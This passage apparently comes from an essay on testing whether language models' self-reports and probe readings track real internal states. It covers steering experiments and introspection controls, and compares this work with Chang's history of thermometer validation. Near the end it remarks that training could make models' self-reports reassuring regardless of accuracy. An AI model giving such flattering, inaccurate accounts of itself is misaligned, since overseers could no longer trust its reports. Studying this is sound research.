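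They then steered the models along each probe's direction while asking for the matching rating. The rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the concept. The conversation stayed the same, so the model could not have inferred its state from a change in its earlier replies. This is fairly good evidence that the models use the states found by the probes when they rate themselves. In two small models, the researchers also tried random directions of the same size, and half of the real probes' effects were larger than any from a random direction.

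The ratings did much worse on discriminant validity. If the happiness rating measures wellbeing, it should agree with the wellbeing probe more than with the other three probes. A rating agreed best with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 cases, and with four probes, chance alone would give 8. On average, the association was somewhat more specific than when the researchers shuffled the probes, but rarely specific enough to be useful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had an association of .77 with the interest probe and .10 with the wellbeing probe. The probes were only partly similar to each other, so their similarity doesn't explain the ratings' poor specificity.

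Steering along one concept and asking about another would give a causal version of Campbell and Fiske's matrix, but Martorell and Bianchi did not do this. Steering towards happiness should raise the happiness rating more than the ratings for interest and focus. If it raised all of them equally, the 25 successes would be evidence of a general effect, such as a more enthusiastic tone.

They also found that the question disturbs what it is meant to measure. Asking it shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with letting the conversation continue. A question about the length of the last reply had as large an effect. Where the rating and the probe were positively and significantly associated, the probe accounted for 13.6% of the variation in the rating when read after the question, but only 2.0% when read before it. The later reading may also partly reflect the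 number the model is about to give. And since the researchers trained the probes on how models write when they act happy or sad, the probes may detect the mood of the text, which need not be a state of the model.

An intervention can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. In a common test of introspection, researchers steer a model by adding the pattern for a concept to its activations, then ask whether it detects an injected thought. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a simple control, in which the steered model is also asked a factual question whose correct answer is "no". If the model detected the change, steering should make it more likely to say "yes" only to the question about injected thoughts. Instead, steering made the model more likely to say "yes" regardless of the question. The shift was practically the same for both questions in all 40 settings, with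 a correlation of .999.

Other controls have given a less negative result. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), researchers asked steered models whether they had hands or could see the user's face. Steering made the models somewhat more likely to say yes, but the increase was smaller than when they were asked whether they detected an injected thought. The paper takes this to be consistent with some real access to internal states. We would also expect this result if steering makes models more agreeable but they still reject the more absurd claims.

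*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts four conditions from earlier work for counting a report as introspective. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, the state's influence must stay inside the model rather than pass through text it has already written, and the report must come from a representation of the state rather than put the state directly into words. A steering experiment mainly tests the causal condition. Researchers can also start from the model's report, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends. If a model says a certain feature led to its answer, removing that feature should make the answer less likely.

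Two measures can respond to the same intervention and still measure different things. Heating a sealed flask of gas raises the readings on both a thermometer and a pressure gauge. Telling temperature from pressure requires a change that affects only one of them, such as slowly compressing the gas while a water bath keeps its temperature constant. The technician would likewise need two kinds of test. Strengthening the state that her probe identifies for "the museum closes at five" should change the odds the assistant accepts and the time at which it tells visitors to leave, but not its answers about ticket prices. Making the statement sound more plausible without giving the assistant evidence for it should change neither the probe's reading nor the odds.

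### How thermometers passed without a standard

Physicists once had to validate thermometers with no standard to check them against. To test whether mercury expands evenly as it gets warmer, they had to know the temperature, which they could only measure with a thermometer. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how they dealt with this circularity.

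People first judged temperature by touch, which can tell hot from cold but is unreliable. Instruments without a numerical scale agreed with touch in clear cases and were more consistent in the others, so people came to trust them over touch. Cronbach and Meehl briefly described this process and called it lifting ourselves by our bootstraps. Experimenters then looked for events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and divided the interval between them into degrees. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at both ends because their makers had set them that way, but they disagreed in between. According to figures in Chang's book, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26.

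In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating the temperature of the mixture. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated temperature. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, which nobody could check without a thermometer already known to be accurate.

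In the 1840s, Victor Regnault found a test that needed no such assumption. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, since they can't all be right if they don't. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he filled them with air of different densities. This gave Regnault a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove them correct, since they could all have shared an error. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by a theory of heat engines, and physicists used this definition to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process, in which people use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, epistemic iteration.

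Researchers who study belief could copy several of these steps. They can use statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" as fixed points, because a model's answers, bets, self-reports and probe scores all agree on them. The technician could easily apply Regnault's test to probes by training ten of them on different sets of true and false statements and comparing their scores for the disputed closing times. If the scores disagreed, she could reject that type of probe without deciding what belief is. Even if they agreed, the probes might share an error, for instance because plausible statements were more often true in all ten sets.

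The comparison with thermometers fails in some important respects. A thermometer and the water around it settle at the same temperature, whatever the thermometer contains, so physicists had a reason to expect that their instruments measured one quantity. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect that a model's bets and its activations reflect one degree of belief, although Smolin and Wilder took a first step for behaviour by fitting a single number to 16 kinds of answer. A small thermometer also barely changes the temperature of a large bath, whereas a single question changed the states in Martorell and Bianchi's models a lot. Finally, developers train models on how to talk about themselves, which could make their self-reports reassuring regardless of accuracy, and every new model may need new checks.

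Two methods can disagree because one word covers two things. In the eighteenth century, people used "heat" both for how hot something is and for how much heat it has taken in. Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while a thermometer in it shows the same reading. He distinguished temperature from quantity of heat, and physicists have measured them separately ever since. If careful interventions keep changing a model's answers without changing the state that a probe detects, or the reverse, researchers may likewise have to split "belief" into separate concepts.
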